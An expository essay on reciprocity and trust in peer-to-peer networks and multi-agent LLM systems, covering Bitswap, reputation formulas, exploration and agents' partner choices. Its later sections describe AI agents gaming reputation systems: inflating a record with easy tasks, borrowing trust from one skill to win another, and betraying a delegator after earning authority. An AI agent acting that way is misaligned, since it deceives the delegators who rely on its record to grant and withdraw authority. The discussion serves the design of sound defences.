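IPFS is a peer-to-peer file system, and Bitswap is the part of it that exchanges blocks of data. Benet (2014), in *IPFS*, designed Bitswap as a lasting marketplace in which computers, called nodes, can trade blocks from any file. Each node keeps a ledger for each partner and calculates a debt ratio:

r = bytes sent / (bytes received + 1).

The node then sends the next block with probability

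1 − 1/(1 + exp(6 − 3r)).

The chance is 95.3% at r = 1, when the two have exchanged equal amounts, 50% at r = 2, and 4.7% at r = 3. After deciding not to send, the node ignores the partner for ten seconds by default. The delay stops a debtor from repeating its request until it succeeds, as a selfish courier could under Sen's rule.

A stranger has a ratio r of 0 and a 99.8% chance of getting a block. If that block is a million bytes long, r jumps to 1,000,000 and the chance of getting a second one is practically zero until the stranger sends something back. Benet calls the rule "merciless to unknown, untrusted nodes" and expects it to resist attackers who create many identities. Under the formula, though, each new identity can collect about one block before sending anything. The design limits this by requiring a computational puzzle for each new identity, so the network's protection depends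 partly on the work needed to create one.

This example applies Bitswap's rule and Sen's to the same series of favours. Every favour is a block of a million bytes, and the giver loses 2 and the recipient saves 4, as in the courier example. Each percentage is the chance that A will grant B's next request.

| Latest event | A's balance | Chance under Sen's rule | Debt ratio r | Chance under Bitswap's rule |
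|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dealings yet | 0 | 50% | 0 | 99.8% |
| A helps B | −2 | 6.5% | 1,000,000 | about 0% |
| B helps A | +2 | 93.5% | 1 | 95% |
| A helps B | 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| A helps B | −2 | 6.5% | 3 | 4.7% |
| B helps A | +2 | 93.5% | 1.5 | 82% |

Once both sides have given something, the two rules produce similar results. With these values, both reach 50% when A has given twice as many favours as it has received. They differ most over strangers, because Bitswap's rule is more likely to grant a stranger's first request and less likely to grant the second.

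The two rules also diverge as the relationship grows longer. Suppose B has done ten favours for A, and A has done 21 for B. A's balance is −2, so under Sen's rule B's chance is 6.5%, the same as for a newcomer that owes one favour. Under Bitswap's rule, r is 2.1 and the chance is 43%. With a ratio, the same absolute debt matters less between partners that have exchanged a lot.

Benet wrote that the formula works in practice and left other strategies to future work. Seven years later, Grisham (2021) still described a thesis on the subject as the first step in implementing and analysing such strategies in Bitswap.

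The Bitswap software in use doesn't apply Benet's formula when deciding whether to send a block. By default, the Go version orders service by workload. *go peertaskqueue* (pkg.go.dev) describes a queue that gives priority to peers with the most pending requests and lowers the priority of those already getting the most service. The ledger affects which connections a node keeps. In *engine*, Stebalien (2019) introduced a score that combines a peer's recent and long-term usefulness and is then raised or lowered by up to 25% depending on the debt ratio.

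That ledger no longer covers the whole relationship either. According to pkg.go.dev's *decision* (2026), the default version still counts bytes in both directions but clears a peer's account when the peer disconnects. Developers can substitute their own scoring rule, as pkg.go.dev's *server* (2026) shows. A separate version written in Rust, Docs.rs' *iroh-bitswap 0.2.0*, calculates scores but doesn't use them, and it queues the blocks a peer asks for without checking what that peer owes.

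### The first favour between strangers

If agents help only those who have already helped them, two strangers never start trading favours. Sen's couriers avoid this because some first requests succeed by chance. In OurGrid, a newcomer gets a processor when no peer with a higher score wants it. An eMule user can get a first upload by waiting, and Benet's design gives a stranger one block almost automatically.

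Each solution leaves someone worse off. Sen's selfish couriers won the short runs because their partners had done the first favours and had too little time left to make up the loss. eMule's queue puts more of the burden on honest newcomers. Queues hold up to 5,000 users by default, according to *Slow Download Speeds*, part of the manual for the related program aMule. A newcomer without credits may wait days or weeks for a file that few others have.

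A generous first favour is safest when the giver loses little by it and is likely to meet the recipient again. An owner who lends an idle processor and can reclaim it at any moment loses little, even if the two never meet again.

### Unequal favours, late repayment and old debts

Sen's rule handles the airport request better than tit-for-tat, under which B would agree to it. Suppose a favour takes B half an hour on average, and the ratio of τ to that average is the same as it was for the couriers. Even if A's errand saved B 30 minutes, the chance that B agrees to the two-hour drive is almost zero.

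The calculation works only if both sides value favours roughly the same way. If A records a large favour to B and B records a small one, A will expect more help than B's ledger justifies. Sen expected large disagreements of this kind to prevent lasting cooperation. Andrade and colleagues propose sending the same task to several machines until enough answers match, which also helps check how much work a peer claims to have done. This makes the ledger more reliable but uses some of the computing power the peers are trying to share.

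Bitswap counts bytes that the recipient has verified, so the quantity is easier to agree on. But it gives no extra credit for a block that only one node has.

Two nodes' records may still differ. In Benet's design, nodes compare ledgers when they connect, and if the entries don't match exactly, both start again from zero. A debtor could therefore lose its ledger on purpose. Benet thought this was unlikely to help the debtor, because it would lose its accumulated trust too, and its partner could treat the loss as misconduct and refuse to trade. But a node already at r = 3 has little trust to lose. If its partner accepts the reset, the node's chance of getting the next block rises from 4.7% to 99.8%, though receiving that block puts it back in debt, with no earlier exchanges on record.

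A partner may also be willing to repay but have nothing the other side wants at the moment. In Benet's design, it then looks for data that its peers want, fetches it and offers it in exchange. The debt ratio gives an established partner time to do this. If A and B have each sent the other 1,000 MB, B can take another 1,000 MB before the chance that A will send it a block falls to 50%. If they have exchanged only 10 MB each, B reaches that point after another 10 MB.

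OurGrid's bonus is much less lenient. After 1,000 hours of work in each direction, B can take about 32 more hours before its score reaches zero. Even then, B can still borrow any processor that no higher-scoring peer wants. This suits resources that would otherwise sit idle. If every favour leaves A worse off, A needs to limit how large B's debt can grow.

The zero floor removes the gain from changing identity for a peer that never gives anything, but not for a debtor that starts giving, because the published formula uses totals from the whole history of the system. Suppose B took 100 hours from A years ago and now gives 10. B's score is still zero under its old name, but it would be 10 under a new one. eMule has the same problem. With megabytes in place of hours, B's multiplier would be 1 under the old name and about 3.5 under the new one.

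If A forgets B's debt, B has no reason to change its name to escape it. Andrade and colleagues note that a peer needs to keep track only of partners whose score is above zero. If A deletes B's account once the score reaches zero, B's next 10 hours count in full. Benet also lets nodes delete ledgers to save space, beginning with the old and small ones. But deletion also erases the record of what an honest partner gave. In the current Go version of Bitswap, an account lasts only as long as the connection, so a partner that drops out and reconnects starts again with an empty ledger.

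## Trust as a prediction, and how it differs from a debt

A ledger records how much a partner has given and taken, but an agent also needs to predict how well that partner will do the next job. Suppose A, B and C store backups for one another. B was generous last month and has since lost its disk. C has taken more than it gave, but has returned every file A left with it.

| Partner | Files stored for A | Files A stored for it | Balance | A's latest requests |
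|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 10 | A owes 30 | 5 failures out of 5 |
| C | 20 | 50 | C owes 30 | 20 successes out of 20 |

A should store B's files and leave its own with C. If agents dropped a partner as soon as it had nothing to offer, B would have had no reason to build up credit while it still had space. C owes A, but that is no reason to avoid C, since C can repay the debt by storing A's next file.

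BitTorrent can use one number both to repay a neighbour and to predict its behaviour, because the recent speed that earns the neighbour a slot is also a fair forecast of its speed over the next few seconds. Over weeks or months, what an agent owes a partner may no longer match what it expects from that partner. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) argue more generally in *Trust* that "trust cannot be reduced to reciprocity".

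*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) argues that trust can't be reduced to a probability, and describes it as a structure of beliefs and goals concerning the partner. On that view, an agent A can believe that its partner B is willing to help but unable to. If B reports that its disk has died, A should stop relying on it at once, before B has failed at anything. An estimate based only on past results won't reflect the problem until B fails. Many systems use such estimates anyway, because an agent can calculate them from its own exchanges.

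### Estimating a success rate

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give the standard formula. They designed it to combine ratings from many customers of online markets, but it works equally well on one agent's own record:

trust estimate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

The formula assumes that, before any dealings, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The partner's record then makes some rates more likely than others. The resulting curve is called a beta distribution, and the formula gives its average. In effect, the agent adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A stranger therefore starts at 0.5, and a partner with seven successes and one failure has an estimate of 0.8.

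The curve also shows how confident an agent can be in its estimate of a partner. An estimate based on 80 successes in 100 trials is more reliable than one based on two successes in two trials.

| | 2 out of 2 | 80 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust estimate | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Chance that the true success rate is below 0.5 | 12.5% | under 0.0001% |
| Chance that it is above 0.9 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Rate that the partner exceeds with 95% probability | 0.37 | 0.73 |

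The estimates are close, but the first partner could be excellent or poor, while the second is almost certainly fairly good. An agent with a single irreplaceable file should prefer the second, but one with many minor jobs to hand out may do better to try the first a few more times.

Jobs don't have to count equally. Jøsang and Ismail allow a partly satisfactory job to count as, say, half a success and half a failure, and they suggest giving valuable transactions more weight. Otherwise an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, warns of this tactic.

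### Discounting old evidence

The beta estimate treats a partner's success rate as fixed. If B had returned 40 files out of 40 before its disk failed, the estimate would be 0.98, and it would fall below 0.5 only after 41 failures in a row.

The usual remedy is to multiply the totals of past successes and failures by a discount λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new result. Jøsang and Ismail tried this on a partner that succeeds 25 times and then fails 25 times. Their formula gives the following results for three values of λ.

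| λ | Estimate after 25 successes | After one failure | Failures in a row that bring it below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 2 |

With λ at 0.7, the agent detects a dead disk after two failures, but it also sharply lowers its trust in a good partner after one chance failure.

Discounting limits confidence too. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, proved that the total weight of the evidence levels off however long the record grows. The limit is 1/(1 − λ), so with λ at 0.9, a thousand dealings count for no more than ten fresh ones. (The paper puts the figure at eight, but its own formula gives ten.)

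Storj, a network that stores customers' files on independently operated computers called nodes, ran into this problem. It audits each node to check that the files are still there and calculates a discounted score from the results. In *Score calculation correct?*, a post on Storj's forum, an operator complained that Storj had paused a node after it passed 11,891 of 11,906 audits. The node's score was 0.599, just under the cut-off of 0.6.

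Storj was using a λ of 0.95, and the posted figures exactly match the effect of ten consecutive failures on a perfect score. Without discounting, the beta estimate would have been 0.999. Neither number is a good guide to the node's reliability. The discounted score turns a short run of failures into a 40% failure rate, while the undiscounted estimate would have barely changed even if the disk had died.

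A later forum proposal, *Tuning audit scoring*, raised λ to 0.999 and the cut-off to 0.96, so that it would take about 40 failures in a row to disqualify a node with a perfect score. In *satellite/reputation*, the note accompanying the change to Storj's software, Cannon explained that the old scores swung so widely that they were likely to disqualify nodes unfairly.

The longer memory also makes the higher cut-off practical. If a node fails 5% of its audits, its score would hover around 0.95, which is far above the old cut-off but below the new one. The drawback is that such a node would need about 1,600 audits to fall from a perfect score to 0.96. New nodes also start with the equivalent of 1,000 successes, so a newcomer scores as high as a node with a long, flawless history.

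The best λ depends on how often a partner's behaviour changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues modelled a partner that moves between four hidden states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. When the partner stayed in the same state less than half the time, the error was lowest with almost no discounting, because the long-run average predicted the next result better than the latest results did. Discounting helped when the partner usually stayed in the same state but sometimes switched. When it almost never switched, the error became very sensitive to the choice of λ, and when it never switched, no discounting was best.

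This makes λ hard to set in advance. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a rule of thumb, λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of dealings over which a partner's behaviour stays the same. But the rule comes with no method for estimating m.

### Letting providers judge themselves

*A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) deals with rapid changes by having each provider, instead of the client, estimate whether the provider is fit for a job. In this model, called Create Assemblies, a client broadcasts a job to the providers. Each provider keeps a weight w between 0 and 1 for every client and type of job, and accepts only if w is at least 0.5. The weight rises by 0.1 × (1 − w) after a success and falls by the same amount after a failure.

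That rule reacts slowly when a provider with a good record starts failing, because the steps are tiny when w is high. A weight of 0.9 takes 17 failures in a row to fall below 0.5. Lygizou and Kalles therefore added a second test based only on the latest job. A provider whose last result did not benefit the client labels itself bad and turns down all but the two lowest grades of work. If it then does well on one of those easier jobs, it removes the label.

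They ran simulations with 100 providers, half of them harmful on average, and scored each service from −10 to 10. They compared the new version with the old one and with FIRE, an established model in which clients choose providers using their own experience and other agents' reports. When providers had a 2% chance per round of switching to a different quality profile, the new version beat the old by about 2 points on average. It also beat FIRE in every interaction except a client's first. When quality instead drifted by small steps, FIRE did slightly better in the long run.

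A newcomer with no experience starts with a weight of 0.5, which is the threshold for accepting jobs, so it can try a job once. If it fails, its weight drops to 0.45 and it stops accepting jobs of that kind. A provider that has done the job for other clients starts with a new client at the average of its existing weights, and it can carry those weights into another network. Inexperienced newcomers still have to learn by failing at jobs their clients need done. The new version performed better than FIRE when up to 10% of providers were replaced each round, but FIRE performed better at 30%.

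Lygizou and Kalles assume that providers are honest and willing. Clients have no say in who serves them, so the model can't protect them from a provider that knows it does a job badly and accepts it anyway. The model solves the problem of B's lost disk if B wants A's files to be safe, but if B gains by taking jobs it can't do, A still needs its own estimate of B.

### One score or one for each skill

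An overall score can mislead even when partners' behavior never changes. Suppose D has succeeded at all 90 of its storage jobs and 1 of 10 translations, while E has succeeded at 72 of 90 storage jobs and 8 of 10 translations. D's overall record is 91% and E's is 80%, so an agent that uses overall scores will send its next translation to D, although E has the better translation record.

Separate scores avoid that mistake but leave less evidence behind each number. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied a compromise that borrows some evidence from related skills:

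estimate for a skill = (successes in it + g × successes in related skills) / (jobs in it + g × jobs in related skills).

If g is 0, each skill has its own score. If g is 1 and every skill counts as related, all skills share one overall score.

Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills in two related pairs. They measured regret, the success an agent gives up by not choosing the best available partner. When partners differed widely and the evidence was only one job per skill, borrowing evidence across skills cut regret to 0.107, from 0.176 with a separate score for each skill. With plenty of evidence for each skill, separate scores did just as well. When partners were much alike, one overall score was enough.

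Borrowing also requires the skills to be related. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed rate made choices slightly worse. Xia and Wang avoided this by estimating the correlation between each pair of skills from the records and borrowing only where it was positive.

They then used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents operate everyday apps. The results covered 168 tasks and 14 agents running on older models such as GPT-4o. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or for music.

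| How the agent is chosen | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 48.8% |
| Best agent for each app | 54.2% |
| Best agent for each task, with hindsight | 79.8% |

Even the modest gain measured from choosing agents by app may be an overestimate. The same tasks are used to pick the best agent for each app and to measure how good it is, so an agent that was merely lucky on one app counts as a specialist. Luck matters more in small samples. The gain in average score was 0.04 with 24 tasks per agent and app, between 0.06 and 0.09 in subsets with about 9 to 12 tasks, and 0.01 on a harder set with about 48.

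Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to correlation between skills, which was lower in the subsets and highest in the harder set. Their data fit that explanation, but also the simpler one that luck inflated the results in the smaller samples. A fairer test would choose the agents using half of the tasks and score them on the other half.

### Turning a record in one skill into trust in another

Borrowed evidence also gives a dishonest agent a way in. Suppose an agent does perfect work on an easy skill, note-taking, and has never attempted a phone task. If it has done n note-taking jobs, its phone estimate is

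(g × n) / (g × n) = 1.

Both g and n cancel, so a single successful job gives a perfect estimate, however little the system borrows. In Xia and Wang's test on the AppWorld records, this agent won all the phone tasks despite having no ability at them, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The agent doesn't have to lie, since its note-taking record can be entirely real.

Limiting how many note-taking jobs count doesn't help, because one is enough, and neither does reducing g. Borrowing only between correlated skills also fails, because honest agents that are good at notes tend to be good at phone tasks too (the correlation was 0.86).

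One defence worked. Borrowing nothing for an agent that has never done a job in the skill concerned brought regret back to 0. The attacker can get around this by attempting one phone task and failing, but it then has to outweigh that failure. With g at 0.1, it needed 64 note-taking jobs to win the phone tasks again. After two or more failures, 64 weren't enough.

The attack takes so few jobs partly because the formula leaves out the beta estimate's imaginary success and failure. If Xia and Wang had included them, one note-taking job would have given a phone estimate of 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, and 24 jobs would have given about 0.77. The attack would still have been possible, but the attacker would have needed more than 80 jobs to pass 0.9.

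The defence disadvantages honest agents that have no evidence of their own, because it withholds the borrowed evidence that would help them most. An excellent note-taker, for example, can't use its note-taking record to get its first phone task. The approach also depends on outcomes that a program can check. For writing or translation, the agent has to rely on someone's opinion of the result.

### Widening an agent's authority as its record grows

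Trust can also determine how much freedom a chosen partner gets. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which an agent with a weak record works under spending limits and mandatory oversight, and one with a strong record works with little supervision. They treat trust as a private threshold that depends on the task, so a record good enough for drafting an email may not be enough for sending a payment. For high-stakes work, even a well-regarded agent would get access only for the duration of the task, sometimes with a human's approval.

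The proposal doesn't specify how long a record should be, but the beta distribution gives a rough estimate. Suppose a delegator wants to be 95% sure that an agent's success rate is above a certain level. Ten flawless jobs support a level of 0.76, and 100 support 0.97. To reach 0.99, the agent needs about 300. If the delegator discounts old evidence with λ at 0.9, the agent can never get past 0.76, because its record never counts for more than ten jobs.

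A delegator that wants to grant wide authority therefore needs a long memory, which makes it slow to notice that an agent has got worse. Tomašev and colleagues would handle sudden declines separately, by automatically cancelling an agent's permissions if its score drops sharply or its behaviour looks suspicious. They also suggest damping score updates so that a task doesn't bounce between agents of similar quality. None of this has been tested experimentally yet, and an agent with a good record on small jobs could still deliberately betray the delegator on a large one.

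They also want delegators to check an agent's present resources and workload, as well as its record, before assigning it a task. A would ask B how much free space it has before sending it a file. A could then learn about the dead disk without losing anything, and could keep storing B's backups to repay what it owes.

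## Attachment to familiar partners

A trust estimate shows an agent which partner has done best so far. The natural next step is to go back to that partner, and the reasoning runs like this:

1. Some partners are better than others.
2. A partner that did well before will probably do well again.
3. The agent's records show which partner is best.
4. The agent should therefore give its next job to the partner with the best record.

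Partners usually differ, and past results are a fair guide to later ones while conditions stay the same. But an agent's records can stay wrong, because it gets new evidence only about the partners it chooses. An agent that overrates a partner keeps using it and soon corrects the mistake, while one that underrates a partner stops using it and gets no evidence that could correct the record. The result can be lock-in, where the agent stays with a familiar partner although a better one is available.

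### How one bad first job causes lock-in

Suppose partner A succeeds at 60% of jobs and partner B at 50%, but the agent starts without this information. It tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average success rate so far.

A fails its first job with probability 0.4 and B succeeds at its first with probability 0.5, so both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A's average is then 0 and B's is 1. B will fail some later jobs, but its first success stays in the record, so its average can never drop to 0. Even after 99 failures in a row it would be 0.01, which is still higher than A's, so the agent never goes back to A.

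The true risk is higher than 0.2. There is also a 0.2 probability that both partners fail at first, which leaves the agent with two averages of 0. It then picks at random until one partner succeeds and stays with that partner permanently. About 45% of the time, that partner is B. This raises the probability of permanent lock-in to B to about 0.29, and some runs that start with two successes also end with B.

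The beta estimate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, helps only a little. After one failure, A's estimate is 1/3, and the agent returns to A only if B's estimate falls to about that level. B's true success rate is one half, so its estimate falls that far only after a run of bad luck, and in about 80% of these cases it never does.

### A bonus for uncertainty

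Exploration means trying less familiar partners to learn how good they are, and exploitation means using the partner that currently looks best. BitTorrent's random slot is a simple form of exploration that takes up a fixed share of a peer's slots, however much information the peer already has about its neighbours.

A more economical method is to add a bonus to each partner's average that shrinks as the agent learns more about that partner. In a standard version called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), the agent picks the partner with the highest

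average success rate + c × √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of the current job, n is how many times the agent has used this partner, and c sets how strongly it explores. Take the unlucky start in which A fails and B succeeds, let B then alternate between failure and success, and set c to 1.

| Job | B's record | A's score | B's score | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 out of 1 | 1.05 | 2.05 | B |
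| 4 | 1 out of 2 | 1.18 | 1.33 | B |
| 5 | 2 out of 3 | 1.27 | 1.40 | B |
| 6 | 2 out of 4 | 1.34 | 1.17 | A |

A's score rises although A has done no more jobs, because t keeps growing while A's n stays at 1. B's bonus shrinks with every job it does. The agent therefore tries A again at the sixth job, and it will keep returning to whichever partner it has neglected, at longer and longer intervals.

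Exploration sends some jobs to B that A would have done better. The next table compares the two rules by regret, counted in successes. The figures for UCB1 are rough and assume that both partners perform at exactly their average rates.

| Jobs | Picking the better average | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | at least 29 | 19 |
| 10,000 | at least 290 | 54 |

Exploring may not reduce the agent's losses over 50 jobs, because the two partners are so similar that the agent can't tell in time which is better, but it reduces them a lot over thousands of jobs. Without the bonus, expected regret grows in proportion to the number of jobs, because a locked-in agent loses the same amount on every job.

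### Language models that settle too early

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to pass each simple arithmetic question to one of two peers, one of which answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the prompt showed how often the model had used each peer and how often that peer had been right. It also included a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. Each model did 30 runs of 50 questions.

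A model typically settled on one peer within the first few questions and sent it nearly all the rest, and in many runs that peer was the worse one. UCB1 spread its choices much more smoothly and favoured the better peer.

Settling early can be harmless. A model that sends all 50 questions to the better peer has done as well as possible, and when both peers had a success rate of 50%, the choice made no difference. Runs in which one peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50% give clearer evidence of a fault, because Qwen still often sent almost every question to the worse peer. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but far less consistently than UCB1.

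A follow-up test on Qwen distinguished a tendency not to explore from an inability to do the arithmetic. The peers' success rates were 60% and 40%. A run counted as lock-in if the model chose the worse peer for most of the last ten questions.

| How the choice was made | Runs locked in to the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Model sees the records | 50% |
| Model also gets the UCB1 formula | 23.3% |
| Model gets scores that a program has computed | 0% |
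| UCB1 chooses without the model | 0% |

With only the records, the model did no better by this measure than if it had chosen at random at the start and kept that choice. When it was given the computed scores, it followed them almost perfectly. For a system built on a small model, the easy fix is to have ordinary code do the exploration arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues also proved that an agent that always chooses the peer with the best average can keep losing successes however long it works. In their example, one peer succeeds 75% of the time and all the others 25%. The agent tries everyone once. With probability at least 1/16, the best peer fails and at least one other succeeds, and the agent then never returns to the best peer. It loses half a success on average in each later job, so its expected regret over T jobs is at least (T − 1)/32. Having more peers makes this bad start more likely,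 because there is a greater chance that at least one of the others succeeds on its first try. With ten peers, the probability is about 23%.

### What forced exploration gains

As a remedy, Choi and colleagues propose Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), which takes the choice of partner away from the language model. Each agent keeps a small statistical model of every peer to predict how useful that peer's answer will be. The prediction depends on the peer's past results, how much its current answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's, and how far the discussion has gone. MACE adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction and picks the peer with the highest total. Under simplified assumptions, its regret (the total loss from imperfect choices) over T jobs grows no faster than √T × log T, so the average loss per job shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a fixed relationship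 between the inputs to the prediction and a peer's usefulness, which may not hold when peers revise their answers during the discussion.

The researchers tested MACE on three sets of questions. In HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two passages, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one passage, and only two of the ten passages were relevant. For hard mathematics problems (Math500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the group was GPT-5 and three much weaker models. In every round, each agent read one peer's answer and revised its own. The table gives the agents' average accuracy after the last round, on new questions with MACE's learning switched off.

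| Who chooses the peer | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 26.9% | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| The language model | 24.3% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| Random choice | 23.8% | 57.6% | 43.9% |
| Always the same neighbour | 24.7% | 54.2% | 45.2% |

The language models did little better than chance when they chose partners themselves. On HotpotQA, a version of MACE without the bonus scored only 19.3%, worse than choosing at random. The bonus alone wasn't enough there either. UCB1, which uses only the peers' past results, scored 22.7%, because the passages moved to different agents with every question and no peer was reliably better than another. MACE could also respond to the peers' current answers, and it learned to favour peers that disagreed with the agent.

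On GPQA, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen was the most accurate of the three other models before any discussion, which weakens Choi and colleagues' use of this case as an example of an arbitrary early favourite. GPT-5 may have settled on the right partner with hardly any evidence for the choice.

MACE also helps less when partners are alike. In a group of four stronger models, its regret was about the same as when the models chose for themselves, though its final accuracy was higher (76.5% against 72.2%). With five copies of Qwen on Math500, it beat the next-best method by about one percentage point. MACE learns by comparing each revised answer with an answer key, which an agent working for a client would seldom have.

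### Saved records and changed roles

Exploring again from scratch with every new batch of work is wasteful if the partners stay the same. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better if they keep their records between batches. Six agents answered HotpotQA questions, and the same two received the useful passages every time, so it was worth remembering who had helped. The agents used MACE to build up records over 40 questions, then answered 40 more, starting either with those records or with blank ones. The researchers repeated this 12 times with each of two models.

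The figures below are the differences that saved records made, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | −7.4% (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0% (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Share of choices that went to another agent with a useful passage, in percentage points | +4.88 (+0.77 to +9.00) | +4.09 (+1.80 to +6.37) |
| Final accuracy, in points out of 100 | −1.26 (−3.15 to +0.62) | +0.23 (−0.57 to +1.04) |

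The records led the agents to consult better partners. But both intervals for the change in accuracy include zero, and their upper ends suggest that a large gain is unlikely.

What happens after an agent chooses a partner helps explain why. On Qwen, the consulted agent had a better answer than the reader in 20.9% of consultations with saved records and 18.7% without them. When the two answers differed, the reader ended up with the other agent's answer only about a quarter of the time. If readers took up better answers at that rate, saved records would lead to less than one extra improvement per 100 consultations.

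The advantage can also be temporary. With Gemma, agents with saved records chose an agent with a useful passage 9.6 percentage points more often than agents that began with blank records during the first half of the questions. The gap fell to 2.2 points in the second half, as the agents that began with blank records mostly caught up.

In a further experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the useful passages went to two different agents after the first 40 questions, so saved records pointed to the wrong partners. The records lowered accuracy by 1.50 points (−2.79 to −0.20), while in a parallel run with unchanged roles the difference was −0.11 points (−1.92 to +1.70). Chu and colleagues had chosen in advance to test whether saved records did more harm with changed roles than with unchanged ones. That difference was −1.38 points (−3.50 to +0.73). Because the interval includes zero, the experiment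 doesn't establish that loyalty to earlier partners lowers accuracy.

After the change, agents with saved records also chose to reread their own previous answer 5.0 percentage points more often (+3.18 to +6.82). Some may have been relying on a record from when they held the useful passage themselves.

When the study let the language models choose partners without MACE, even a recent model committed early. With Gemma 4, released in 2026, each agent consulted practically the same partner every time. Gemma 4's regret was still somewhat lower than with random choice, while Qwen3-32B, which varied its partners a little more, did slightly worse than random.

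### Favouring a partner's group

An agent can also extend its attachment from partners it knows to strangers who resemble them. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied this in societies of eight agents, each split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw what others had given it. It then made one-off decisions in which it could also keep points. Favouritism is the points it gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the other candidate.

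The group label alone mattered less than earlier experiments had suggested. It typically produced about 6 points of favouritism when the agent lost nothing by giving points away, as in those experiments, but about 2 when the agent could keep the points. Ten rounds of past exchanges added another 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The favouritism extended to newcomers who had the group's label but had never dealt with anyone.

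To find out what the agents had learned, Chen replaced the real exchanges with scripted ones. In one script, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, the candidates' past behaviour conflicted with that of their groups. Each group favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent, and the candidate from the other group had always been generous to it.

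| Favouritism after each script | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Individuals contradict their groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

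Nearly all the models copied the behaviour they had seen, favouring their own group if its members did so and the other group if that was the custom. When a candidate's own record contradicted the group's, the 11 stronger OpenAI models relied on the individual's record, while the four smallest relied on the group's. These tests hid the group labels. When the labels were shown, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o again slightly favoured the stingy member of their own group.

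When they actually played the ten rounds, the three newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, instead split their points evenly and showed almost no favouritism afterwards. Astra split evenly in 590 of 592 replies. This doesn't mean that all three are impartial, because Astra and Sonnet shared evenly from the start and so never saw any other behaviour. In a society scripted to be partisan, those two took sides about as strongly as GPT-4o. Only Opus largely refused to favour its own group there, although it did copy favouritism towards the other group.

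The size of the effect of past exchanges depends on how the prompt describes the task. With GPT-4.1 mini, a plain-prose version of the prompt eliminated the effect. With the nine stronger models, the effect appeared in all four wordings that Chen tried.

In a separate experiment, agents in groups of unequal wealth were offered the chance to change groups without losing any points. Eight of the 15 models never accepted, and six more accepted at most 10% of the time. Even members of the poorest group stayed, usually explaining that the other members had returned their support. This may not be lock-in, because members of the richer group had spent ten rounds favouring one another, and nothing in the agents' experience suggested that they would share with a newcomer.

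### Attachments that move with the memory

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) could tell whether these attachments come from an agent's character or from its records. They let 50 agents communicate freely on simulated social platforms, with no task. Each agent had a fixed written persona and a memory it wrote itself. The researchers ran the same world ten times.

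Agents contacted many others at first and then dropped most of them. Two agents that had been in touch for seven hours in a row had about a 90% chance of continuing for another hour. By the end, an agent had about three lasting partners, and 58% of its lasting contact was with one of them. This narrowing depends on the model, since agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept up contact with 39 of the 49 others.

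Near the end of one world, the researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but kept their personas in place. They compared the next 24 hours with a continuation without the swap. With Leonard's memory, Jacquelynn sent 37% of its messages to Leonard's old partners and 10% to its own. Without the swap, Jacquelynn sent all of its messages to its own partners. Leonard's regular partner, Mary, sent Leonard 574 messages in the unchanged continuation. After the swap, Mary sent Leonard none and began writing to Jacquelynn instead.

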